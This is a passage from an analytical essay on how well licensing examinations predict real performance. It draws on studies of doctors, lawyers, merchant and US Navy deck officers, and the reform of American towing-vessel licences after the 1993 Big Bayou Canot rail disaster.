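*The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) covered 60,958 admissions to Pennsylvania hospitals for heart attack or heart failure between 2003 and 2009. The doctors in charge were 2,525 graduates of foreign medical schools, all of whom had taken the clinical knowledge part of the American licensing examination. After allowing for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals, each extra point was associated with a 0.2% fall in hospital deaths, and a standard deviation of about 20 points with a 4% change in the risk of death. The examination covers clinical knowledge in general, so its ability to predict results for two heart conditions is some evidence that the average over many questions reflects more than a doctor's luck with particular cases.

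The largest of these studies, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024), covers the American Board of Internal Medicine's certification examination, which doctors usually take after finishing specialist training. It followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists (doctors who specialise in caring for hospital inpatients) and 455,120 admissions of patients insured by Medicare, the American public programme mainly for older people. Within seven days, patients of doctors in the top quarter of examination scores were 8.0% less likely to die and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. By thirty days, the difference in deaths was 3.5% and there was no clear difference in readmissions.

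About 3.5% of all the patients died within seven days, so an 8% reduction amounts to roughly three fewer deaths per thousand admissions. The correlation between doctors' scores and whether each patient died would be only about 0.006, because most patients survive whoever treats them and most deaths have little to do with the doctor's knowledge. Correlation is therefore a poor measure of an examination's value when the outcome is rare and serious, and the medical results can't be compared directly with the 0.30 from hiring research.

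Gray and colleagues also examined the milestone ratings that supervisors give doctors at the end of training. Although supervisors had watched the trainees work for years, doctors with high overall ratings had no better results than those with low ones on any outcome studied. The estimate for deaths within seven days was 2.7% higher for the highly rated doctors, with a margin of error from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. The findings therefore don't rule out a modest benefit. Supervisors in different hospitals may also apply different standards, which would make their ratings harder to compare than scores on an examination everyone takes.

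Milestone ratings predict later work better when the measure is how patients feel about their care. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* reports that ratings of professionalism and communication predicted what patients wrote about a doctor's behaviour in the first year of independent work. American licensing scores predict later examination scores but often not supervisors' opinions. In family medicine, the review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* found that licensing scores were associated with later examination scores but not with milestone ratings. Good performance in medicine has several parts, and a test of one may not predict another. An authority that wants doctors who diagnose correctly and listen to their patients needs to assess both skills.

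ABIM (2025), the certifying board itself, announced a newer result from more than 4,000 hospitalists on its new continuing assessment, in which doctors answer up to 30 questions every three months and may look things up. The top quarter had 8% fewer patient deaths within seven days than the bottom quarter. Unlike the earlier hospitalist study, this one compared scores with the results of patients treated in the two years *before* the assessment, so it doesn't show that scores predict later work. It does support the idea that the questions measure something that matters to patients, even in an open-book format.

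Examining bodies did much of this research on their own examinations. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that Gray and others who wrote the 2024 hospitalist study work for the certifying board, and the Medical Council of Canada took part in both Alberta studies. Examining bodies hold the scores, so their involvement is hard to avoid. The main results come from large samples and the effect sizes are plausible, but independent researchers should repeat the analyses.

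### Lawyers

The evidence for the bar examination looks much worse at first sight. *Putting the Bar to the Test* reports the Nevada study, whose researchers wrote to all 1,414 lawyers admitted in the state after sitting the examination between 2014 and early 2020. The 524 who took part rated themselves and named supervisors, fellow lawyers and a judge who could rate them on 26 skills, including negotiation and legal research, on a scale from 1 to 5.

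Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher on the bar examination received ratings about 4% higher from judges and 2% higher from supervisors, but no higher from fellow lawyers. About half of those who had failed at the first attempt received ratings at or above the average. The researchers concluded that the examination does not meaningfully predict whether someone will be an effective lawyer. Nevada Lawyer (2023), the state bar's magazine, described the relationship between the ratings and scores on the multiple-choice part as "negligible, although positive".

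The percentages may understate the relationship. The researchers divided each difference by the five points of the scale, but most ratings fell between 3 and 5, so even a large gap between two lawyers would be a modest percentage. They also report that the overall score explained up to 12% of the variation in ratings, depending on who gave them. At 12%, the correlation is about 0.35, which is above the average for job knowledge tests. The study therefore doesn't show that the bar examination is worse than other knowledge tests. The examination may be an ordinary predictor that looks weak because it decides who can enter a profession.

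The ratings have problems too. Participants chose their own raters, and no fellow lawyer gave a rating below 2.5. Supervisors, judges and colleagues agreed with one another only modestly. All of this tends to hide any relationship between exam scores and performance at work. However, the sample included 84 lawyers who had failed at first, so it covered scores below the passing mark.

Disciplinary records suggest a stronger link. *Putting the Bar to the Test* describes a 2017 study of 7,256 Tennessee lawyers, in which Kinsler found that those who passed the bar exam on the second attempt were twice as likely to be disciplined as those who passed on the first. But discipline is rare, affecting about 0.25% of American lawyers in 2019, and it falls mostly on those who work alone or in small firms. Lawyers with low scores may be more likely to work in these settings, which would explain some of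 the link.

Nevada has acted on the criticism. Weatherford (2025) reports in *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering* that the state's supreme court approved a new licensing examination that year, which includes supervised work for real clients.

### Prediction and cause

Archer and colleagues reviewed research on medical and other health licensing examinations from 2005 to early 2015. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, commissioned the review while planning its own national examination. Only 24 papers contained evidence about validity, and the rest were mostly opinion or description. The review found correlations between scores and some patient outcomes, but no study showing that patients became safer after a country introduced an examination. No study had compared results before and after an examination was introduced, or used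 a similar country as a control.

High scorers also tend to get jobs in better hospitals, where patients would do well under almost any doctor. If that explained the whole correlation, turning low scorers away wouldn't save anyone, because their replacements would work in the same poor hospitals. Gray and colleagues largely addressed this by comparing doctors within the same hospital, and the difference in deaths remained.

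Examination results may also predict later work because both reflect personal qualities such as diligence. Suppose diligent people study harder and check their patients more carefully, but the knowledge itself makes little difference. The examination would still be useful for deciding whom to admit, since it would keep out careless doctors, but making those doctors memorise more would do little for their patients. Evidence that a test is useful for selecting people is therefore not enough to show that preparing for it improves their work.

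Excluding people also has a downside that correlations don't measure. For a patient, the relevant comparison is between the low-scoring doctor and whoever would otherwise provide the care. Where doctors are scarce, that may be an exhausted colleague or nobody.

Most of the strong medical evidence concerns doctors who treat hospital patients for internal illnesses, but boards in other specialties would like to rely on it too. Kane argued in 1990 that the evidence should depend on the conclusion, so a board that applies these findings to its own examination should support any doubtful assumptions this adds. The board assumes that its examination covers the knowledge its own doctors use, and that their patients' results depend on that knowledge to a similar degree. This is fairly plausible for a specialty such as kidney medicine, where much of the work also consists of diagnosis and choosing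 drugs. It is much less plausible for surgery, where results also depend on manual skill that a written examination can't test. The same doubt applies to naval officers' written tests, which researchers need to check against actual ship handling.

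## Do certificates of competency predict how officers handle a ship?

Most seafaring countries apply the same rules to deck officers on merchant ships. The rules come from the 1978 International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Each country issues its own certificates of competency, but the convention sets the minimum standard candidates must meet. IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code* explains that amendments in 1995 added a detailed code of competences and required governments to show IMO how they comply.

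### What a candidate has to show

IMO's *STCW Code Table A-II/1* covers officers in charge of a navigational watch on ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. For each competence, it lists what candidates must know, how they can demonstrate it and how an assessor should judge them. To show they can keep a safe watch, candidates take an examination and offer evidence from at least one of four sources: service at sea, service on a training ship, simulator training, or training on laboratory equipment. National authorities decide the form of the examination, which may be written papers, oral questioning by an experienced mariner, or both.

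Two officers can therefore hold the same certificate even though one demonstrated watchkeeping aboard a ship and the other in a simulator. For radar, IMO is stricter and requires evidence from both a simulator and service at sea. For manoeuvring, it also accepts training on a scale model large enough to carry people.

The criteria for judging candidates are broad. An officer must keep a proper lookout "at all times", for example, and her changes of course or speed must be "timely". No assessor can watch a candidate at all times, so even the official standard requires assessors to extrapolate from a short observation. IMO also doesn't define how early a change must be to count as timely. The right moment to turn depends on the other ships and the water around them, so some vagueness is unavoidable, but it means two assessors can judge the same manoeuvre differently.

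### Is a day in the simulator worth six at sea?

The National Research Council's *Simulated Voyages* (1996) points out that a written examination can show what a candidate knows but not whether she can keep doing the work. Candidates must therefore also serve a minimum period at sea, so that they meet real traffic, weather and crews before they take charge. At the time, the convention required three years for a first certificate, but approved training could replace two of them.

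A National Research Council committee found neither research nor records to support the minimum of three years at sea. Authorities checked how long candidates had served, but no national or international standard covered what they had to do in that time. Cadets at the US Merchant Marine Academy spent a year aboard merchant ships and completed a set project. Cadets at the state academies made three training cruises of about 60 days each, and sailors who rose through the ranks usually had no programme. A candidate could spend most of her sea time in empty ocean and still satisfy the rule. Assessors learn more about a candidate from varied exercises than from a long series of similar ones, and varied practice is probably more useful too.

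The US Coast Guard had also begun to let simulator courses replace some sea time, counting each simulator day as up to six days aboard ship. It wanted to encourage simulator training and help the maritime academies meet the convention's minimum. The committee found no technical basis for the ratio. The only study it could find that directly compared what people learn in a simulator with what they learn on board had just appeared in the Netherlands. Most of the mariners and employers it consulted were sceptical or ambivalent, and pilots' groups asked the Coast Guard never to apply the policy to pilots.

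In the Dutch study, MarineSafety International Rotterdam, a simulator training firm, and the research institute TNO examined how much simulator training could replace a cadet's first 30 days at sea. They compared cadets who had received only three weeks in a simulator with cadets who had completed their sea time. They estimated that a simulator day was worth 7.25 days at sea (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 11.15), so about four days in the simulator would replace the 30 days at sea. At the ends of the interval, it would take fewer than three days or more than nine.

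The Coast Guard's ratio of six to one falls inside that interval, although the Coast Guard didn't derive it from such evidence. A committee of American maritime academies proposed 60 days of credit for a 40-hour course, a ratio of twelve to one, which is just outside the interval.

It is plausible that a day in a simulator can teach more than a day at sea, because an instructor can fill an hour with close encounters that a ship might not meet in a month. But a ratio for one skill doesn't apply to the others. A simulator day might be worth seven days at sea for learning to avoid collisions and almost nothing for learning to manage an exhausted crew. The National Research Council notes that unplanned and sometimes stressful situations at sea build confidence, authority and the ability to deal with people.

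IMO's member states are now discussing the same exchange as part of a full revision of the convention. By February 2025 they had identified more than 400 gaps in the rules, and a year later they began work on amendments. *IMO STCW Review* (2026), from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, reports that under the provisional outcome of a meeting on the deck and engine chapters, candidates for a first certificate could replace up to three months of sea service with simulator training. More than 37 flag states supported the change. The states will settle the ratio and the types of simulator when they resume in spring 2027. The Institute expects them to adopt the amendments in late 2030, but IMO still lists the date as undecided.

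That leaves time for a better trial than the Dutch one. Researchers could train one group of cadets at sea and another partly in simulators, then test both groups aboard a ship. Testing them only in a simulator would favour the cadets who had trained in one.

### The US Navy tests its qualified officers

The convention doesn't apply to warships. In the US Navy, a ship's captain decides when a junior officer is ready to be an officer of the deck, who leads the team that drives the ship. This decision works much like a certificate of competency. *Navy Readiness* (2019), by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the requirements. Among other things, candidates must stand at least eleven watches under instruction and take part in nine special operations, such as refuelling from another ship under way.

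Beyond these requirements, captains use their own judgment, and the Navy had given them no common standard of proficiency. Officers in one group discussion told GAO they had qualified on classroom and simulator work alone, without standing a watch at sea.

In 2017 the destroyers USS *Fitzgerald* and USS *John S. McCain* collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. The Navy then checked how well its qualified officers could drive a ship. *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Dearth, 2019) describes the check and analyses its results. Between January and March 2018, the Surface Warfare Officers School tested 164 officers of the deck from 61 ships. The school chose them at random from officers on their first tour of duty, and none could decline.

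Each officer took two written tests, one on the collision regulations and one on navigation, seamanship and ship handling more broadly. The officer then took over a watch in a simulator and followed a planned route through a moderately busy traffic separation scheme, in which ships keep to lanes. The school's staff played the rest of the bridge team, wearing civilian clothes so that their higher rank wouldn't unsettle the officer.

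A senior assessor who had commanded a ship played the captain, following a script that listed each hazard, the expected decision and the questions to ask. At each hazard, the assessor marked how the officer communicated with the captain and other vessels, applied the rules and carried out the agreed manoeuvre. Officers agreed in writing not to reveal the scenario to those who had yet to take it.

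Of the 164 officers, 27 finished with no concerns, 108 with some concerns and 29 with significant concerns. The school's officials told GAO that the 29 probably should not have been qualified at the time, because their faults included breaking fundamental rules of ship driving. If the sample was representative and the officers' results were independent, the true share of first-tour officers who would have finished with significant concerns was between about 12% and 24%.

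According to an internal message that Navy Times obtained, most officers avoided close encounters, but those who got into one often couldn't act fast enough to avoid a collision. The message says the officers had a firm grasp of the rules but struggled to apply them, especially in poor visibility. But Cunha and Dearth report low pass rates on both written tests. The two accounts may be compatible, because the Navy requires 90% on the rules test, so an officer can know most of the rules and still fail.

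The results of the 108 officers in the middle are harder to interpret, because "some concerns" could describe someone who drove the ship safely with a few faults or someone who wasn't yet proficient. The pass rate is 82% if the middle grade counts as a pass and 16% if it doesn't. News reports that nearly 85% of officers' performance had raised concerns were accurate, but they combined people who needed a little coaching with people who shouldn't have been in charge.

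The 29 weakest officers came from 20 ships. On eight of those ships, another officer in the sample had finished with no concerns. Poor training across a whole ship therefore can't explain all the failures. On those eight ships, a very good officer and a very weak one held the same qualification, so the rest of the crew could learn little from it about how good the officer on watch was.

### Were the officers simply inexperienced?

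Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who commanded the Navy's Pacific surface force, replied that the check had targeted the least experienced officers. The Washington Times (2018) quotes him as saying that ships had tried to put forward their "most seasoned" people but the Navy had refused. He was pleased with the results and denied that they showed whether officers were safe or unsafe. He told Defense News, whose report Navy Times carried, that the findings were "sobering" and described the 164 officers as a random sample with "a wide range of experience". Some had qualified only weeks earlier, while others had stood watches throughout a deployment.

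Brown's two descriptions can both be true, since first-tour officers are junior compared with the rest of the fleet but vary widely among themselves. His reply is a good reason not to apply the results to captains or to officers on later tours. It is a weaker defence of the qualification, because the qualification allowed these officers to take charge of a watch as soon as they earned it.

Everyone in the main sample had qualified, so the results can't show whether qualified officers handle ships better than unqualified ones. In May and July 2018, the Navy also gave the same assessment to 18 trainees who had just finished a trial version of a new ship-driving course and had never served at sea. GAO reports that some of them outperformed qualified officers with more than a year at sea.

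For this kind of scenario at least, the captain's approval did not reliably identify the better performers. This doesn't mean that the trainees were ready to take charge of a destroyer. There were only 18 of them, and they had just finished a course built around the kind of driving that the assessment covered.

### Which officers did better?

Cunha and Dearth used regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with officers' performance when the other factors stayed the same. This is useful because the factors overlap. An officer whose ship spends more time at sea, for instance, will probably have both more days on watch and more practice in traffic lanes.

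| Factor | Relation to the simulator result, other factors being equal |
|---|---|
| Score on the rules-of-the-road test | Some evidence of a positive relation |
| Score on the broader seamanship test | No evidence of a relation |
| Days as officer of the deck | Positive |
| Experience of traffic lanes and of berthing at a pier | Positive |
| Experience of anchoring and of refuelling at sea | Weak evidence of a relation |
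| Experience of dense traffic | Negative |
| Months aboard ship or on deployment | No evidence of a relation |
| Time since a course on managing the bridge team | No evidence of a relation |

In one version of the analysis, officers with more than 60 days in charge of a watch were 15 percentage points more likely to pass than those with fewer. The negative result for dense traffic is odd, and Cunha and Dearth suspect the questionnaire caused it. Each officer decided what counted as dense, so someone from a quiet port may have called traffic dense that an officer based in Japan would have considered normal.

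The abstract and introduction are more favourable to the written tests than the detailed results are. The abstract lists skills, knowledge and experience as meaningful correlates of proficiency, and the introduction reports that officers who passed either test did significantly better in the simulator. The later discussion reports only some evidence that the rules test is related to simulator performance, and none for the seamanship test in any version of the analysis. The discussion is a better guide because it compares several versions, but a larger or more precise study might still detect a modest relation for the seamanship test.

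The "skills" in the abstract are the assessor's marks for leadership, performance under stress and three other aspects of the same simulator run. Officers who passed the stress category were 42 percentage points more likely to pass overall, but this mainly shows that an assessor who liked part of a performance also tended to like the whole of it. The marks don't predict anything, because they were given for the same performance they are supposed to explain.

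Hiring research suggests a likely reason for the difference between the two written tests. Job knowledge tests predict performance better when employers write them for one job than when they cover a whole occupation. The rules test covered the main problem in the scenario, how to behave towards other ships, while the seamanship test covered a much wider range of topics. For example, one of its multiple-choice questions asked which force would most affect a vessel that sits deep in the water with little of its side showing. An officer might need to know that at some point, but doesn't need it to keep to a traffic lane.

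Cunha and Dearth suggest that the school could write questions that match the scenario more closely. This would probably raise the correlation, but the test would then be less informative about anchoring, berthing and everything else the scenario left out.

### The second round

The school tested another random sample of 66 officers in 2019, this time at the end of their first tour. In *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency*, Cunha and Salazar (2020) found that the scores had almost the same distribution as in 2018. Again, officers who knew more did better in the simulator, but experience no longer correlated with proficiency.

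A sample of 66 officers is too small to rule out an effect of experience, since a true correlation of 0.24 would fail the usual test of statistical significance about half the time. The officers' experience did vary widely. The median officer had 200 hours on watch, while one in twenty had 18 hours or fewer and another one in twenty had 855 or more. But total hours on watch, like total months at sea, don't record what happened in that time.

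Skills also fade without practice. Most of the 66 officers hadn't stood a watch in the previous 90 days, and under Navy rules an officer with a gap that long has to meet extra requirements before returning to the bridge. Their results may therefore partly reflect forgetting, as well as how much they had learned.

Research on pilots also suggests that experience matters. Cunha and Dearth describe a 1990 study by Hammon and Horowitz of American military pilots, whose logbooks record every hour in the air. Pilots with more career hours made better carrier landings, dropped bombs more accurately and won more practice dogfights. Recent hours also helped with landings and manual bombing. The 2018 ship study had much cruder data on experience, because officers estimated their own and ticked ranges as broad as 21 to 99 days. Errors of this kind tend to hide a real link between experience and performance.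 The Navy began issuing logbooks to its ship drivers in 2018, but GAO found that some officers filled them in poorly or not at all.

### Why one scenario leaves so much unexplained

About 80% of the variation in the 2018 results remained unexplained in many versions of Cunha and Dearth's analysis. The criterion was a single run in a simulator, and no predictor can do well against a criterion that depends heavily on chance or on the choice of task. The unexplained variation therefore doesn't show that written tests and experience hardly matter.

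In the Navy's study of machinist's mates, the reliability coefficient for one engine-room task was 0.19, which means a sailor's overall ability could explain at most 19% of the variation in performance on a single task. If ship handling varies from task to task as much as engine-room work does, a perfect measure of an officer's overall ability would still leave 81% of the variation in one run unexplained.

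The same figure implies that an unreliable measure of performance can make a test look much less predictive than it is. Suppose a written test correlates 0.20 with the result of one run. The correction that hiring researchers use for unreliable ratings gives 0.20/√0.19, or about 0.46. That would be the test's correlation with an officer's average over a great many varied runs, provided that the test is unrelated to the rest of the variation. The traffic-lane scenario contained several encounters, so it was probably more dependable than one engine-room task, and the true correction would be smaller. Nobody can say how much smaller, because each officer did the scenario only once.

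A longer assessment would settle the matter. Cunha and Dearth consider adding an anchoring, a refuelling and a harbour transit to the traffic-lane scenario, but they warn that testing a large sample this way could take up too much assessor time and too much of the simulator time that ships need for training.

Even if simulator results were perfectly reliable, doing well in a simulator would not be the same as handling a ship well. The school's staff had the impression that graduates of university officer-training programmes with simulators did better than graduates of programmes without them. If so, some of the difference between officers' results may have come from familiarity with simulators.

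### Assessors and the questions they ask

Much of the remaining variation may come from the assessors who gave the marks. One senior assessor graded every officer in Norfolk, Jacksonville and Everett, another graded those in San Diego, a third those in Pearl Harbor, and a fourth those at the two bases in Japan. An officer's home port was significantly related to all seven outcomes that Cunha and Dearth examined, but they can't tell whether officers in some ports handled their ships better or some assessors marked more generously. Assigning assessors at random would have separated the two explanations.

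The assessors also had no common method for reaching an overall grade. Some appear to have added up their marks, while others estimated a total. Officers with the same total across the five skill categories sometimes got different overall grades. The assessors agreed about the extremes but not about the middle. Every officer with a total below nine raised at least some concerns, and no officer with a total above eight raised significant concerns.

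Ship handling is harder to divide into steps than the engine-room tasks, where checklists kept the examiners in agreement. The National Research Council notes that there are many acceptable ways to handle a ship, and that experienced masters may not accept the one a computer or an assessor counts as correct. For example, the Navy's script began by letting officers change the radar's settings before they took over the watch. The Navy has little written guidance on these settings, but an assessor could still mark down anyone who chose an unusual one.

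A strict checklist would make the marks more consistent, but it might penalise an unusual decision that an expert would recognise as good. For a licensing test, the best compromise is probably to use a checklist for clear errors, such as failing to report a ship that the captain wanted to know about, and have at least two assessors judge the rest.

Merchant navy examiners face the same problem when they question candidates. Researchers filmed simulator tests on a Swedish master mariner programme, where the results count towards official radar certificates. The examiners followed each student's manoeuvres from the next room, then came onto the simulated bridge to ask questions. One question was about the relation between a ship's speed, its turning radius and how quickly its heading changes.

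The examiners did not ask the question consistently. Sometimes they supplied part of the answer, and sometimes they pointed to the instruments, which turned an abstract question into a practical one. They were also the students' teachers, and a good teacher helps a stuck student in this way. In a test, though, such help means that two students with the same knowledge can receive different marks.

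Eleven of the school's navigation instructors later watched some of the recordings. One objected to the question because a student could answer it correctly without being able to make the turn. His objection concerns extrapolation, while the uneven prompting is a scoring problem. A school could correct either without affecting the other. Marking from recordings would help with the scoring, because the examiner could no longer prompt students and a second examiner could mark the same performance.

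Computers mark all candidates alike and don't prompt them. But in 2011 the maritime researchers Victor Gekara, Michael Bloor and Helen Sampson criticised standardised assessment in shipping for focusing on basic operations, such as holding course and speed and keeping a safe distance from other vessels. They argued that it neglects comprehension, analysis and evaluation, which STCW also requires.

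The criticism is not entirely fair to simulators, since keeping a safe distance in heavy traffic takes considerable analysis. It applies better to multiple-choice tests, where the question describes the problem and lists the possible responses, so the candidate only has to recognise the best one. An officer on the bridge has to notice a hazard, such as a fishing boat, before choosing a response. Multiple-choice tests can still be useful, and in both Navy rounds the officers who knew more tended to do better. These tests provide reliable evidence, more so than simulator exercises, but about a smaller part of the job.

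### Accidents

A certificate of competency is supposed to prevent collisions and groundings, so the most convincing evidence would compare the accident records of officers who did well in their examinations with those of officers who did badly. Both Navy analyses instead used performance in a simulator, so their results can't show whether an officer with a high score is less likely to hit another ship.

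The Navy's records would have made such a comparison difficult. Cunha and Dearth explain that the Navy didn't usually record an officer's ship-handling experience until after an accident. Investigators could find that an officer involved in a collision had little practice, but not how many equally unpractised officers had completed their tours without a collision. The Navy also had no systematic record of how well its officers could handle a ship.

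Accidents are also rare enough to require very large samples. Suppose 1% of the officers in the lower half of examination scores have a serious accident within five years, compared with 0.7% of those in the upper half. That difference would be valuable, but researchers would need about 15,000 officers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In March 2019 the Navy had only about 8,400 surface warfare officers of all ranks. The world's merchant fleets employ far more people, but many governments hold their examination results and accident reports.

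Researchers would also have to account for the hours each officer spends on watch and the traffic he or she meets. If shipping companies send their best officers through the busiest straits, high scorers could have as many accidents as low scorers despite being safer in any given situation.

Research on road haulage suggests a more practical approach. Cunha and Dearth cite Lueck and Murray (2011), who found that American truck drivers with a citation for failing to signal a lane change were up to 96% more likely to crash later. Such violations are much more common than crashes, and they show how drivers behave when no examiner is present. The equivalent at sea would be a record of how often an officer passes too close to another ship or turns too late. Ships already broadcast their positions and courses, so researchers could in principle match close passes to the officer on watch, then check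 whether officers with better examination results have fewer.

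## How do licences deal with work that the test did not cover?

Because a deck officer's certificate rests on a few exams and exercises, regulators add rules about what she may do with it. Some rules limit her to certain ships or waters. Others require more training or practice before she takes on different work or returns to work she hasn't done for years. Each rule depends on an assumption about which skills carry over from one kind of work to another, or how long they last.

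### Limits and what they assume

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Training & Certification Guidance* sets out the limits on British certificates. One certificate allows a master to command ships below 500 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume) in near-coastal waters, which extend 150 miles from a safe haven in the UK and 30 miles from Ireland. Hovercraft masters need a separate certificate.

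The American equivalents include the U.S. Coast Guard's *Manning Requirements* and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Master and mate (pilot) of towing vessels* (2008). The table gives examples from both countries and one from aviation.

| Rule | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on size and waters | British near-coastal master's certificate | Size and distance from shore account for most of the difficulty |
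| Endorsement for particular work | American drilling-rig manager's licence, valid only for the type of rig and mode of operation it names | The regulator knows which kinds of work need separate skills |
| Type rating | Airline pilots need one for each type of large aircraft, and officers of high-speed ferries need one for their craft | Craft of one type are nearly interchangeable |
| Familiarization | American officers must get to know each new ship before starting work | The officer or employer can tell when she knows enough |
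| Local pilotage | Round trips on the Lower Mississippi as an observer | Watching someone navigate a river teaches an officer to do it |
| Supervised service | A year as an apprentice on an American towing vessel | The supervisor is competent and the year is varied |
| Recency | Six months at sea in the five years before applying for a British certificate | Skills last about that long, and any sea service maintains them |

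Some of these assumptions are weaker than others. The American familiarization rule covers how the ship manoeuvres, how its navigation equipment works and what to do in an emergency, but sets no test or minimum time. Recency periods also vary more than rates of forgetting plausibly do. The US Navy imposes extra requirements on officers who haven't stood a watch for 90 days, while a towing officer on the Lower Mississippi needs only one round trip in five years.

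Tonnage is a poor guide to difficulty when a small vessel moves a large load. A towboat 85 feet long may push six barges, each nearly 200 feet long, and its tonnage doesn't include theirs. In *Licensing and Manning for Officers of Towing Vessels* (1999), the U.S. Coast Guard rejected a limit on the barges' tonnage as unmanageable, because one tow can combine full, half-full and empty barges.

### The old towing licence

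Until 1973, American law required a licence to navigate a towing vessel only if it ran on steam, although diesel had gradually replaced steam after the Second World War. Accidents increased, and in 1972 Congress created a licence for operators of uninspected towing vessels (those outside the Coast Guard's inspection programme). Candidates needed three years' experience, including six months of training or duty in the wheelhouse, and took a written test of 115 to 130 questions. The regulations reduced the knowledge required because many towboat operators had little formal education.

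Until May 2001, some officers licensed for other ships could operate towing vessels without a towing licence. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Licensing and Manning for Officers of Towing Vessels* (2001) explains that a master of inspected, self-propelled vessels could operate a towing vessel up to the tonnage on his licence, as could mates and first-class pilots licensed for inspected vessels above 200 tons. The rule was based on the assumption that anyone who could handle a ship could also handle a tug or towboat with barges.

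Much of what a master learns on cargo ships also applies to towing, such as the collision rules and chartwork. But a master could spend a career on cargo ships without learning that a tow can break up, that a towline can pull a tug over sideways, which mariners call girting, or how tugs with different propulsion systems behave. In 2013 the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Voluntary Towage Endorsement Scheme* listed these among many things that a towing master should understand.

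### Big Bayou Canot

The reform began with an accident in Alabama. Before dawn on 22 September 1993, the towboat *Mauvilla* was pushing six barges up the Mobile River when thick fog came down. The pilot looked for a tree to tie up to, lost track of his position and turned into a side channel, Big Bayou Canot. There he mistook a railway bridge on his radar for another tow and decided to moor to it. The barges pushed the bridge 38 inches out of line, and minutes later an Amtrak train ran off it, killing 47 of the 220 people aboard.

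The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that the radar was working and would have shown the junction. The pilot had learned to use radar on the job, without formal training, which the licence didn't require. He had failed the written test several times before passing, and the Coast Guard set no limit on attempts. The NTSB concluded that such a test cannot assess whether someone can handle a vessel and its equipment in varying conditions, so employers have to check this themselves.

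Between 1991 and 1993, his employer gave him 19 written evaluations, which rated him "good" or "excellent" in every category. The categories included respect for authority and getting along with the crew, but none covered radar.

More local knowledge would probably not have saved him. He had passed the mouth of the bayou on a towboat two days earlier, and his training log recorded about 150 sessions at the wheel. But he lacked experience in fog. He told investigators that he had often worked at night, "but we don't operate in fog". Company policy was to tie up when visibility fell to almost nothing, which kept fog out of the training, but pilots still had to navigate in fog to find a tree to tie up to.

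The accident was a weak argument against letting ships' masters operate towboats, because this pilot held the specialised towing licence. Officers on radar-equipped inspected vessels of 300 tons or more had to take a radar course, so the broader licence would have prepared him better in that respect. A narrow scope makes a certificate more reliable only if the test covers the hard parts of the narrower job.

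*Board ends probe but can't decide whom to blame* (Deseret News, 1994) reports that the NTSB's members agreed on what had happened but not on how to divide the blame among the pilot, his employer, the railway companies and federal agencies. According to the Coast Guard, the board attributed the accident partly to the Coast Guard's failure to set higher licensing standards.

### What the reform changed

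The Coast Guard's first proposal, in 1996, drew 787 letters. According to MarineLink's *Harbor Assist Towing Vessels*, licence holders and companies considered the new rules "unnecessary overkill". The 1999 version would have barred even masters with unlimited licences from towing vessels unless their licences specifically authorised it. The Coast Guard revised that version a month before it took effect in May 2001.

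New entrants now took the written examination after 18 months' service and became apprentice mates, also called steersmen. They then steered under direct supervision for at least a year before they could stand a watch alone as a mate. A master's licence took four years in all. The old system had let people take charge after three years, while the new one let them stand a watch after two and a half, with a master on board. The main change was therefore that candidates learned the theory first and then had a supervised year in which to apply it.

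To become a mate, an apprentice had to complete either an approved course or a Towing Officer's Assessment Record. The record lists practical tasks, with criteria for judging each one. An instructor initials a task once the candidate has had training in it, and a designated examiner initials it after watching the candidate do it competently. Some tasks apply to everyone and others only to particular waters. Masters and mates of ships above 200 tons could still take charge of a towing vessel, but they now needed a completed record or a towing endorsement.

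The Coast Guard also stopped treating an ocean endorsement as valid for the Mississippi and its tributaries, because oceans "do not have parallel shores". A towing officer who wanted to add these rivers to her licence needed 90 days of observation and training there, and had to complete any unfinished parts of the record.

Judging competence from the record takes much less extrapolation than judging it from the old test, because the record samples many tasks, on a real vessel, in the waters where the candidate will work. But examiners record only that a candidate succeeded, and the rule doesn't require them to note how many attempts it took. The record also doesn't guarantee that the candidate has worked in difficult conditions. She could complete it in a clear summer and first face thick fog when she is alone on watch.

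The examiners' independence is a bigger worry. One commenter on the proposed rules suggested two examiners per examination, one from the Coast Guard and one from the company. The Coast Guard called this excessive and too expensive, and encouraged companies to find examiners among their own staff. A company has good reason to keep incompetent people away from its boats, but it may also be short of mates. The *Mauvilla* pilot's evaluations show how generous an employer's assessors can be. The new record is harder to complete carelessly, because the examiner signs for particular tasks instead of a general impression.

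The Coast Guard was stricter about simulators than it had been on other points. When two comments proposed counting a day in a simulator as three days at sea, the Coast Guard replied that neither gave any basis for the ratio. The National Research Council had criticised the Coast Guard's own six-to-one ratio for the same reason.

### The cost of narrow licences

If every difference in the work needed its own licence, mariners would spend much of their careers qualifying. Many who wrote to the Coast Guard objected that they might have to change routes at short notice, and that endorsements would limit where they could find work. Others wanted a separate endorsement for each river. The Coast Guard refused because it thought the extra paperwork would outweigh any benefit. It left companies to make sure their crews knew each stretch of river.

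The Coast Guard estimated the cost of the reform at about $9.7 million over ten years. Its figures imply roughly $3,200, excluding paperwork, for each of the 320 people who entered the trade every year. The figures leave out the cost of travel to examination centres and of jobs that qualified people had to turn down. A shortage of endorsed officers could even make the work more dangerous if those who remained had to work longer hours.

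Relying on companies is cheaper, but it only works if they meet their responsibilities. In 2018 the towboat *Natalie Jean* capsized on a river in minor flood, and two of its crew died. Professional Mariner reports that, according to the NTSB, the operator had not followed its own safety management system when it hired the pilot.

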